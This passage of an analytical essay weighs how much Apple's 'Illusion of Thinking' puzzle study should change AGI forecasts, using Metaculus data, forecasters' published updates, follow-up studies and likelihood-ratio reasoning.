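2. The models Apple tested don't have it.
3. So AGI by this route is remote.

Gary Marcus drew the best-known conclusion about AGI from the study. He argued from the models' failures on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle that the chances of models like Claude or o3 reaching AGI "seem truly remote".

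Hardly anyone expected those models to become AGI, so the argument bears on timelines only if "models like Claude or o3" includes their successors, and the later record on those is mixed. Marcus also attached no year or probability to "remote," which makes his claim hard to evaluate in hindsight.

The argument reached newspaper readers on 9 June 2025, when The Guardian's *Advanced AI suffers ‘complete accuracy collapse’ in face of complex problems* quoted Marcus's line that people who see LLMs as a direct route to transformative AGI are kidding themselves. The other outside expert quoted, Andrew Rogoyski of the Institute for People-Centred AI at the University of Surrey, said that the industry was "still feeling its way" on AGI and that its current approach could have reached a "cul-de-sac". OpenAI declined to comment.

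Rogoyski's reason was that the models "lose the plot" on complex problems while doing well on easier ones. But that is true of almost any system that is still improving, so it doesn't by itself show that the current approach is a cul-de-sac. He did call the cul-de-sac only "potential". Digital Watch's *Apple study finds AI fails on complex tasks* kept that hedge but reported that Marcus and Rogoyski had called the findings alarming, a word neither man uses in the remarks The Guardian quoted. RCR Wireless wrote that the results challenged "the AGI concept", which is a different claim, because LLMs could be a dead end even if the concept of AGI is sound.

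The Guardian published Marcus's own argument the next day. His article, *When billion-dollar AIs break down over puzzles a child can do*, ends with the line about people kidding themselves. In the newsletter version, he goes on to say that other kinds of neural network may eventually thrive, especially any that work better with symbols. He does say in the Guardian that future forms of AI may greatly benefit humanity, but a reader could easily have concluded that AGI itself was remote, when Marcus had argued only that LLMs would not lead there directly.

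### What an AGI has to be able to do

The Guardian's news story defined AGI as a stage at which a system can match a human at any intellectual task. Marcus's conclusion does not follow from the Hanoi result under that definition because, as he notes himself, many people also fail with eight disks. Marcus rejects that definition, but the newspaper used it when reporting his conclusion.

Marcus defines AGI as combining human adaptability with a machine's reliability, so the models' failure in the study counts directly against calling them AGI. He would not entrust global infrastructure to a system that fails to carry the one, even though people sometimes make the same mistake.

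His definition partly describes what AGI *should* be, though, and the AI that companies actually build may not match it. A system that could do most office work but sometimes made mistakes in long calculations would fail his test and might still put many people out of work. A forecast of when that will happen needs a less demanding standard.

It is also unclear where the reliability has to come from. A reader of the ACM's copy of the essay objected to Marcus's vision of combining human and machine strengths: "We already have this, so that obviously isn't what you meant." The objection has some merit, because a person with a computer already combines the two, as does an LLM with a code interpreter, though less impressively. Marcus complains that the code LLMs write isn't reliable either. That may be true, but Apple's experiments did not test it.

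The researcher who reran the Hanoi test that June readily conceded that AGI in Marcus's sense requires writing out 1,023 moves without a mistake. But people have a kind of general intelligence that doesn't require this. Scientists use it to come up with ideas, construction workers to solve problems on site, and salespeople to persuade customers. It also includes knowing when to write a program, so a model that offers a script instead of the list has shown some of this intelligence. Its score of zero for the list is therefore little evidence that it lacks general intelligence.

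This definition is closer to what most people mean by general intelligence, but it has no threshold, so two people could watch the same model for a month and disagree about whether it qualifies. Some failures in the study would also still count against a model under this definition. For example, a person with broad competence could presumably solve the river-crossing puzzle with three pairs of actors and agents.

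Some forecasters define AGI by the work it can do because they need a definition they can check. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, did so in its 2026 report *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*. Under its definition, an AGI system must be on sale and must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.

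Failing the Tower of Hanoi puzzle without tools hardly matters under this definition, because no employer would forbid the system to use a computer. General unreliability could matter a great deal, because "every" includes occupations such as auditing and air traffic control, where one error in a few hundred steps is too many. The definition therefore gives some support to Marcus's concern about reliability, but little to his use of the puzzle to illustrate it.

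Small changes in wording can move a forecast by decades. *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?* describes a 2023 survey of machine-learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The researchers' combined forecast reached 50 percent in 2047 when the question was about AI that outperforms people at all *tasks*, but in 2116 when it was about all *occupations*. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be similar, but they are 69 years apart. None of the shifts in forecasts after the Apple study was nearly that large.

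### Three forecasts the study could affect

Even people who agree on a definition can be forecasting different things:

- LLMs alone: whether a model that only produces text will ever amount to AGI.
- LLMs with tools: whether a system built around an LLM, with a code interpreter and other software, will.
- Any route: when AGI will arrive, whatever it is made of.

"The Illusion of Thinking" tested LLMs without tools, so its results are most relevant to forecasts that LLMs alone will reach AGI. Few people now forecast this, since LLM products come with tools.

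Failures on the long Hanoi puzzles are almost no evidence of limits in LLMs with tools, because a short program solves those puzzles. Failures on the short puzzles are slightly stronger evidence, to the extent that they suggest trouble with finding a method, because the model still has to choose a method before a tool can carry it out.

If LLMs look like a dead end, the effect on forecasts of AGI by any method depends on what else the forecaster expected. Someone who thought LLMs were the only serious candidate should expect AGI later, while someone who already thought other methods would get there first should barely change their estimate. AGI could even arrive sooner, because some of the researchers and computer chips now devoted to LLMs could go to whatever came next.

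Marcus's own position makes sense only if these forecasts are separate. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, published in January 2026, Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, said that long-standing sceptics such as Marcus and the AI researcher Yann LeCun had once thought AI able to replicate a human worker was decades away, if it was coming at all, but now thought it was probably about ten years away.

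The ten-year figure can be consistent with "truly remote", since Marcus could think that LLMs will never reach AGI but that something else will by the mid-2030s. Wiblin took the figure from a 2025 article by Helen Toner, who works on AI policy, so it may not capture Marcus's view exactly. It also doesn't show that the Apple study lengthened his timeline. If anything, his predicted dates for AGI had moved closer over the years, while his opinion of LLMs stayed much the same.

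### What the forecasts did

Metaculus, a website that combines its members' predictions, has two long-running questions about AGI. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) sets the lower bar. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) is more demanding and requires skill in robotics as well. These are the median answers from before and after the study, including one that Longterm Wiki preserved in February 2026:

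| Date of forecast | First "weakly general" AI | First general AI |
|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2025 | 14 October 2026 | July 2031 |
| July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | 2033 |
| 20 October 2025 | 9 May 2027 | October 2033 |
| January 2026 | – | November 2033 |
| 26 February 2026 | – | April 2033 |
| 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | October 2032 |

Both medians were later in July 2025 than at the start of the year. The Apple study appeared in between, but so did five months of other news. Without readings from just before and after 7 June, nobody can tell from these figures whether the study had any effect. Metaculus members may have had it in mind, but the medians don't show their reasons. The "weakly general" median moved by only a week between July and October, so there is no sign of a delayed reaction as the story spread.

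The table is also hard to reconcile with the usual account of 2025, which Wiblin shares, that optimism lasted through the first half of the year and faded in the second. The median date for general AI moved about 28 months later over the year, and at least 18 months of that shift had happened by July.

Some of the movement in the table is probably due only to the passage of time, since a median forecast can move later when early dates pass without the event. At the end of 2024, Metaculus members gave a 25 percent chance that weakly general AI would arrive before 1 September 2025. A forecaster who reached that date without seeing such a system, and who had learned nothing else, would move their median to the date by which they had originally given a 62.5 percent chance of arrival (the 25 percent now ruled out plus half of the remaining 75). In the old forecast, that date falls between October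 2026 and May 2029.

This may also help explain why the two medians moved in opposite directions between October 2025 and July 2026. The median for general AI came a year closer, as one would expect in a period of rapid progress, while the median for weakly general AI moved 15 months further away. Much more of the probability for weakly general AI was in the near future, so more of it was ruled out as the months passed without such a system.

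### The reasons forecasters gave

Forecasters who publish their reasons are more useful for this question. The AI Futures Project is a small research group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research that year. Its members forecast two milestones. The first is an Automated Coder, an AI so good that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for software engineering. The later one, which the group calls "AGI", is AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

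At the end of 2025, the group moved its forecasts later. Wiblin says that its first model had not accounted for improvements getting harder to find, and that including this added one to two years. Newspapers, including The Guardian, reported the change. In January, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that the articles contained "substantial errors".

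By April the forecasts had moved earlier again. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for AGI moved about a year and a half earlier. The main reason was that they now thought the length of software tasks models can complete, as measured by METR, was doubling about every four months rather than every five and a half. Kokotajlo was also impressed enough by Claude Opus 4.6 to lower his requirement for an Automated Coder, from succeeding 80 percent of the time at tasks that take a person three years to doing so at tasks that take one year.

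The August forecast came slightly closer still. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two methods to the one based on task length. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The other, which they prefer, extrapolates coding uplift, which is how many times faster a company's programmers work with AI than without it.

In the simple version of the uplift method, Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is now 2, that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20, and that uplift minus one doubles every five months. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in spring 2028. The starting value is disputed. A METR study found an uplift of at most 1.2, though METR thinks its figures are too low, while Anthropic's staff estimated theirs at about 4. Starting from 1.2 delays the result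 by only a year, to spring 2029, so the doubling time matters more.

All three methods gave similar dates, which the group found encouraging, but it admits that its members may have unconsciously biased their estimates towards what they already believed. The August dates assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down, so they are earlier than a prediction without those assumptions would be.

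The reasons listed for the April revision don't include the Apple study, and none of the three August methods uses it. That isn't surprising, because the group is making forecasts about LLMs that use tools, and its evidence comes from programming, where models can run their code and see whether it works.

Wiblin doesn't include the study either among his reasons why timelines lengthened during 2025, although some of those reasons resemble it. The closest is that training on mathematics and code had not produced the broader ability people hoped for. Reasoning models got much better at problems with checkable answers but still couldn't be relied on to book a flight. He regards this failure to generalise as important, but the evidence for it came from people trying to use the models for ordinary jobs.

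Wiblin also thought that much of the recent progress had come from letting models think for longer, which is expensive to repeat. Training them to reason was proving very inefficient too, because a model may write hundreds of pages and then learn only whether its answer was right. Unlike Apple's team, who doubted that more thinking would help, Wiblin thought it worked but worried that it cost too much and that there weren't enough chips to keep increasing it.

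Six months later, Wiblin had changed his mind about part of this. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) cites an analysis by Redwood Research, which found that completing a task with AI still cost about 3 percent of what a person would charge, even as the tasks got longer. That finding and several other developments, including useful coding agents and rapidly growing revenue, had made his expected date for AGI about a year earlier.

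Wiblin recalls that in autumn 2025, people in the industry were saying that AI could not do significant jobs until it became a hundred times more reliable or acquired some missing ability, such as learning on the job. After Claude Opus 4.5 came out, programmers began leaving it to work alone for hours. As far as Wiblin could tell, delegating had become worthwhile because the chance of a mistake at each step had fallen far enough, not because anyone had added the missing abilities. If he is right, reliability was a real obstacle, as Marcus said, but more of the same training was enough to overcome it for this kind of work.

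FRI's panel is much more cautious. Its median expert expects AGI by 2050, and its median superforecaster, someone with an exceptional forecasting record, expects it by 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and it counts as having arrived once more than half the panel agrees that it exists. The dates aren't directly comparable to the AI Futures Project's dates for an Automated Coder, which has to replace only software engineers. In the first survey, the superforecasters most often expected AI to be the technology of the decade, but by the eighth they most often expected it to be the technology of the century.

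Wiblin still thinks AGI could take until the mid-2030s, partly because AI remains poor at messy work such as running a shop, and partly because current models may lack some crucial ability that present methods can't easily teach. His first example is generalising far outside the training data, the weakness Marcus has been writing about since 1998.

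## How far one study should move a belief

Marcus thought the Apple study should sharply lower people's hopes for LLMs, while the forecasters who explained why they had changed their minds didn't mention it. They were partly judging different claims, and the same experiment can be strong evidence for one claim and very weak evidence for another. Probability theory offers a simple way to work out how strong the evidence is for each.

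A reader starts with the odds they would have given on a claim before seeing the evidence. They multiply those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

Evidence that is equally likely whether a belief is true or false has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it shouldn't change the belief. The reader therefore needs to consider whether an optimist about machine reasoning would have expected Apple's result, as well as whether a sceptic would have.

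### One result and two claims

The probabilities in these examples are illustrative and don't come from data.

A reader might initially give a 50 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 1, to the narrow claim that mid-2025 models cannot reliably execute a 255-move procedure unaided. The chance of near-zero scores on the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi might be 95 percent if the claim is true, but only 5 percent if it is false, because the test would have to be badly broken. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19, so seeing such scores should raise the reader's odds to 19 to 1, or 95 percent.

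The broad claim is that the current approach has a lasting barrier to general reasoning. Suppose a reader starts out 30 percent confident in this claim, which is odds of 3 to 7. If the barrier exists, the chance of a result like Apple's is perhaps 90 percent. Suppose the chance is still 70 percent without a barrier, because one generation of models could fail from stopping too early, accumulating small errors, or having too little practice. The result is then 0.9 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.3, times as likely if the barrier exists. Multiplying the reader's odds by 1.3 raises their confidence from 30 to only about 36 percent.

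Someone who would have been surprised by Apple's result in a world without a barrier should move much further. Each row of this table starts from the same 30 percent and keeps the same 90 percent chance of the result if the barrier exists:

| Chance of the result if there is no barrier | Likelihood ratio | Belief in the barrier afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.3 | 36% |
| 50% | 1.8 | 44% |
| 30% | 3 | 56% |
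| 10% | 9 | 79% |

Sceptics and optimists could start from the same probability and still end up anywhere between 36 and 79 percent. The public dispute was largely about this ratio, although hardly anyone described it that way.

Apple's design makes a low likelihood ratio more plausible. The team could keep adding disks until the models failed, and any model with an output limit must fail eventually, so the collapse in accuracy is almost no evidence of a lasting barrier. Where and how the models failed is more informative. Near-total failure on a 24-move Checker Jumping puzzle is harder to explain away than failure on 255 moves of Hanoi, which makes it the best starting point for defending a higher ratio.

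With the same numbers, the reader's belief would have changed more if the models had avoided a collapse. The ratio would have been 0.1 ÷ 0.3, or one third, and belief in the barrier would have dropped from 30 to 12.5 percent.

### Counting the other studies

One complaint about the Apple study was that it used only four puzzles. Marcus replied that the four puzzles provide "converging evidence" with dozens of earlier papers, including some of his own. He also cited two new papers, a test of language rules from Tal Linzen's group at New York University and a Salesforce test of AI agents in business.

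Gary Marcus had made much the same argument in October 2024, in *LLMs don't do formal reasoning*. He put an earlier Apple study alongside language models' failures at planning, long multiplication and following the rules of chess, and called the pattern "too broad and systematic" to dismiss.

Several weak studies that point the same way can, in principle, justify a large change in belief. Ten independent studies, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.3, would raise a 30 percent belief in the barrier to about 86 percent. But multiplying the ratios is valid only if, once the reader assumes that the barrier does or doesn't exist, one study's result doesn't help predict the next one's.

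Suppose instead that every result depends on one shared cause, such as a habit of abandoning long tasks. If the models have the habit, every study finds a collapse, and if they don't, none does. After the first collapse the other nine were certain, so they add nothing:

| Studies finding a collapse | Belief if the studies are independent | Belief if they share one cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 36% |
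| 3 | 48% | 36% |
| 10 | 84% | 36% |

Real studies fall somewhere between these extremes, and the ones Marcus relied on fall in quite different places.

Linzen's study, *RELIC* (Petty, Hu and colleagues, 2025), is the closest to Apple's. It gave models a made-up grammar and a string of symbols and asked whether the grammar could produce the string. For example, if the rules are S → A B, A → A A, A → x and B → y, one can start from S and replace letters to produce "x y" and "x x y" but never "y x". The grammars in the test had up to 500 rules like the first two, which replace one letter with two, and the strings had up to 50 symbols.

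Most models did well on small grammars and short strings, but all of them fell to about chance on the largest grammars. OpenAI's o3 did best, scoring 70.4 percent overall, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Token use rose with string length, peaked at roughly a tenth of the limit and then fell. In the models whose working the researchers could read, token use began to fall at about the point where the models stopped applying the rules and started guessing from superficial features such as the string's length.

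This rules out two possible explanations for Apple's result. The answer is a single yes or no, so length can't be the problem, and the grammars are random, so the models can't have seen them in training. The team also finished running OpenAI's models on 1 May 2025, weeks before Apple's paper appeared. But the study covers the same generation of models, and they probably failed for the reasons critics had proposed for Hanoi. Some models abandoned a long procedure, and others made errors that accumulated.

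Petty and colleagues also found that the amount of reasoning the task requires grows faster than the length of the string, so they predicted that any model with a limited reasoning budget would resort to guessing beyond some length. That prediction holds whether or not there is a lasting barrier, which is a reason to put the chance of a collapse if there is no such barrier closer to 70 percent than to 10. However, the models stopped well short of their budgets, and the team thinks a better strategy could have let the models solve some of the hard cases.

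The Salesforce study is much less like Apple's. *CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on office tasks such as routing customer complaints and checking price quotes, using a simulated company's database. The agent either received the whole request at once or had to ask for missing details from a simulated user who gave them out bit by bit.

Marcus quoted the 35 percent success rate from the version with follow-up questions, which he thought "presumably would require reasoning and algorithmic precision". The researchers examined 20 failures by Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model, and found that in nine of them the agent hadn't obtained all the information it needed. Failing to gather information is a serious fault in an office assistant, but it differs from the fault that Apple's puzzles exposed.

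Two other results fit badly with Marcus's use of the study. Reasoning models did far better than standard ones. With business clients and complete requests, OpenAI's o1 scored 47.5 percent and GPT-4o 26.7. And the easiest category for the stronger agents was following a company's set procedures, where Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 83 percent with business clients and 90 percent with consumers. (The paper's headline fall from 58 to 35 percent also mixes the two groups. Gemini's score fell from 54.1 to 35.1 percent with businesses and from 58.3 to 30.0 with consumers.)

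The earlier Apple study lies between the other two. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) took 100 school maths questions from a popular test and made 50 versions of each by changing the names and numbers. They also made harder versions with extra conditions, and others with an irrelevant remark. In one of the latter, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and got 185.

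These questions have short answers and need only a few steps, so neither giving up nor accumulated error explains the mistakes well. That makes the study more independent of the puzzle results than Mirzadeh and Samy Bengio's work on both would suggest. The team attributed the mistakes to LLMs being "not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and imitating steps from their training data.

Its own scores for four OpenAI models make a lasting barrier look less likely, however:

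| Model | Names and numbers changed | Two conditions added | Irrelevant remark added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.7% | 72.4% | 54.1% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

The added conditions sharply lowered GPT-4o-mini's score but didn't lower o1-preview's. The irrelevant remark lowered both scores, o1-preview's by about 15 points and GPT-4o-mini's by nearly 38.

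The evidence for the study's best-known finding, that changing only names and numbers lowers scores, has also weakened. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the 25 models, all of them open, and accounted for differences in question difficulty. Only eight models showed a statistically significant change. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, and accounting for this removed the effect in half of the remaining cases.

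The retest found no significant drop, but it could have missed a real one, since 100 original questions leave a margin of about six points on a score of 90 percent. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede in an appendix that the drops they found aren't significant under some other researchers' assumptions. The retest didn't cover the questions with irrelevant remarks added, which provide the stronger evidence.

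The studies Marcus cites are much stronger evidence that current AI is unreliable than that it faces a lasting barrier to reasoning. He wrote that the Salesforce and Apple results together make it clear that "the current tech is not to be trusted". Failures with different causes strengthen that conclusion, because an agent that forgets to ask, miscounts kiwis and loses track of disks is unreliable in three ways. They add less support for a lasting barrier, because the study most like Apple's mainly repeats Apple's evidence and the Salesforce study is mostly about something else.

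He was also collecting failures. A list of papers in which models fail will always support the same conclusion, so a fair count would have to include the tests that newer models passed.

### Sixty years of claimed limits

The researcher who reran the Hanoi test in June 2025 argued for a smaller update on historical grounds. People have announced fundamental limits of neural networks since the 1960s, usually by conceding that the systems do impressive things, showing that they fail in some simple setting, and concluding that the impressive part is an illusion. The researcher gave six examples from memory, and these five cases cover most of the ground:

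| Claimed limit | What happened |
|---|---|
| A single-layer network cannot compute "one or the other but not both" | Still true, but networks gained more layers |
| Plain, fully connected networks cannot learn important parts of language | The field moved to other designs, which write fluently |
| Networks are so flexible that learning is intractable in the worst case | In practice, training worked far better than the worst case |
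| LLMs cannot learn about causes from text | Later studies found correct causal reasoning that memory alone doesn't explain |
| LLMs fail simple puzzles and long sums | Newer models solve many of them, but long sums without tools remain hard |

A single-layer network provably can't be trained to output yes when exactly one of its two inputs is 1 and no otherwise. Such a network multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and outputs yes if the total exceeds a threshold t. It should output no when both inputs are 0, so t can't be negative. It should output yes when either input alone is 1, so both weights must exceed t. But then the two weights together exceed 2t, which is at least t, so the network wrongly outputs yes when both inputs are 1.

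So the critics were right about that network, and later systems got past the limit because engineers changed the design. Whether this counts as a failed prediction depends on what "the current approach" means. Neural networks that learn from data survived as a general approach, but for that particular design the barrier was real and lasting. Claims about LLMs are ambiguous in the same way, since a future system could still be called an LLM and differ a good deal from Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

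The list is also selective. The researcher claimed no expertise in this history and chose claims that have well-known answers. The list leaves out the promises that optimists failed to keep, which Marcus described in October 2024 as a quarter century of "real soon now". A fair test would require checking how every such claim from, say, 2015 turned out, including the ones that nobody now remembers.

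A track record should affect the reader's starting probability, not the likelihood ratio of the new study. Laplace's rule, (k + 1) ÷ (n + 2), gives a crude starting probability when k of n past claims held up. If none of six did, the starting probability is 12.5 percent, and a ratio of 1.3 raises it to about 16. If two of the six did, under a narrower definition of "approach", it is 37.5 percent, which rises to about 44. Six hand-picked cases can't support either figure, but the choice of definition changes the result more than Apple's experiment does.

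Some weaknesses have lasted. Models from 2026 still collapse on large enough problems, and irrelevant remarks have caused errors for years. Marcus traces evidence of the second weakness to a 2017 study by Robin Jia and Percy Liang at Stanford, and GSM-Symbolic found it still severe seven years later.

More recent evidence on distraction is mixed. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, turned 100 maths questions into 4,473 tests. Gemini 2.5 Flash coped well with irrelevant sentences, while the weaker GPT-4o-mini did not. But all four models she tested did badly on questions with an impossible premise, working out an answer instead of pointing out the problem.

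All four models also failed when the prompt contained conflicting instructions. This is weaker evidence about reasoning because some of the instructions were written to look like commands from an administrator, and following one may show obedience rather than a failure to reason.

### "It's wrong" and "we knew it all along"

Marcus found it hilarious to hear both of these replies to the Apple paper at once, and reported that one person had made both within minutes. Both replies imply that the paper should change a reader's beliefs only a little, but for different reasons.

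People who call the study wrong mean that the test produced its result. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a version of Lawsen's joke paper, concludes that Apple's results "do not support claims about fundamental reasoning limitations". If a faulty test would have produced the same scores whatever the models could do, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the study should not change anyone's belief. That reasoning applies to the unsolvable River Crossing puzzles, but not to the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi.

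People who responded "We knew it all along" accepted the result but considered it old news. Someone who was already 95 percent sure of the narrow claim has odds of 19 to 1, which a likelihood ratio of 19 raises to 361 to 1, or 99.7 percent. The change is small because their confidence was already high, not because the evidence is weak. The same evidence should move a newspaper reader from 50 percent to 95 percent, so people who were less sure shouldn't ignore the study just because others expected its result.

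A person can consistently hold both views if they are about different claims. For example, someone can think that models obviously make mistakes in long procedures and that Apple was wrong to infer a barrier to reasoning from those mistakes. But it would be inconsistent to say that the eight-disk failure was purely an artefact and that everyone knew models couldn't solve the eight-disk puzzle.

"The Illusion of the Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking", Pro and Dantas's follow-up to Lawsen's paper, argues that the experiment's constraints created the illusion of a collapse, but that models really are brittle in "sustained, high-fidelity, step-by-step execution", according to its abstract as quoted by Economist Writing Every Day. The claim about brittleness has held up better, since the Hanoi collapse persisted after the impossible tests were removed. Still, this amounts to a large update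 on the narrow claim and a small one on the broad claim, roughly in line with the illustrative numbers.

Marcus had a good answer to people who said they already knew about the weakness. He asked why, if they knew, they thought these models were "the royal road to AGI". Someone who knew about the weakness but had never considered it when forecasting AGI might rightly change their forecast a good deal after reading the study. Most of that change would come from old evidence they had neglected until they read Apple's paper.

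By the same reasoning, the study should hardly have moved Marcus, whose view was already firm. A likelihood ratio of 1.3 would take someone who was 90 percent sure of a lasting barrier to only 92 percent.

### The 2022 argument about GPT-3

Marcus had a similar dispute in 2022 with a blogger who had noticed that new versions of OpenAI's GPT models no longer made most of the mistakes on Marcus's published lists. Marcus agreed that newer models were more likely to answer any given question correctly. But he saw no sign that they had come to understand the world, and he offered to bet that he and a colleague could find plenty of failures in GPT-4 within a day.

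The blogger declined Marcus's bet because he also expected plenty of failures to be found. Both men thought this outcome nearly certain, so its likelihood ratio was close to 1. Marcus would almost surely have won, but neither man would have had a reason to change his mind. Similarly, in much of the 2025 argument, critics showed that models fail at some problem size, which most of their opponents had never denied.

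The blogger argued that GPT-3, which has about 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2, was better at reasoning, and that a run of improvements is a strange basis for predicting a dead end. He put the odds that scaling would be enough near 50–50. When he asked a five-year-old the questions Marcus had used, she got 73 percent right and GPT-3 got 63 percent. He took this as a sign that poor answers don't necessarily mean an ability is missing. One child is a tiny sample, but her result illustrates that a system can score low because it is still developing.

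He also published forecasts that could prove right or wrong. He gave a 66 percent chance that by 2030 a language model would make few or no embarrassing errors in everyday reasoning, for example by beating a ten-year-old. He gave the same chance that AGI would develop from deep learning without the deliberate neurosymbolic additions that Marcus thinks necessary. That second forecast could be hard to settle, since Marcus already counts a model that writes and runs code as a success for neurosymbolic AI.

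A useful bet about the Apple study would also have needed an outcome on which the two sides disagreed. They could have bet on whether a model released within a year would solve Checker Jumping with four checkers of each colour, without tools or hints, in at least 20 of 25 runs. Suppose someone who believes in the barrier gives this a 20 percent chance and someone who doesn't gives it 70 percent. Failure would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.8 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.7, and would raise a reader's belief in the barrier from 30 percent to 53 percent. That result would be much stronger evidence than the original collapse.

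### What an argument for a lasting limit needs

The researcher who compiled the history of claimed limits also described what would make such a claim convincing. Its proponents should base it on a strong trend or an applicable mathematical result, not a few toy problems. They should also address the reasons people are optimistic about LLMs, such as the models' ability to write code, and explain why the limit will last when many people are working to remove it.

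Apple's study gives little evidence of a trend. It tested models from a single winter on four puzzles and proved no theorem. The closest it comes to a trend is its comparison of standard and reasoning models, in which the reasoning models collapsed at a higher level of difficulty. *The Illusion of Thinking* describes both kinds as eventually meeting "the same fundamental limitations", but training had already moved the point of collapse, which is a reason to expect that more training would move it again.

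"The Illusion of Thinking" tests the reasons for optimism somewhat better, though still not well. Much of the optimism is about agents that use tools, which the study excluded. Its most relevant experiment is the one that put the algorithm in the prompt, because an assistant that can't follow written steps would be a problem in almost any job. That failure would count against the optimists only if someone also showed it in work people actually want done. The Salesforce study tested agents on such work, and the stronger agents did best at following procedures.

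The paper's main evidence that the limit will last is the drop in thinking tokens, which could equally be a learned behavior that developers can train away. A mathematical argument would be stronger, but the theoretical results that Petty and colleagues cite weigh against a lasting limit. They show that models of this type can in principle solve the grammar task if their working can grow long enough, though this takes a great deal of computation.

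The researcher thought there were better arguments than Apple's that these models might be a dead end. The computation used for training can't keep growing exponentially for long, and models are still sensitive to how a question is worded and still make things up. GSM-Symbolic showed this sensitivity by adding irrelevant remarks to problems, so on this view the same Apple team had produced a better critique the year before. These arguments are all empirical and could turn out to be wrong, since models had been getting harder to trick and more reliable.

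These standards may slightly favor optimists. No experiment on existing models can show that a limit will survive every future improvement, so a critic could be right and still fail to meet them. But the claim that a barrier will last is a prediction, and it needs some argument about the future. So does the claim that the remaining weaknesses will disappear because scores have been improving.
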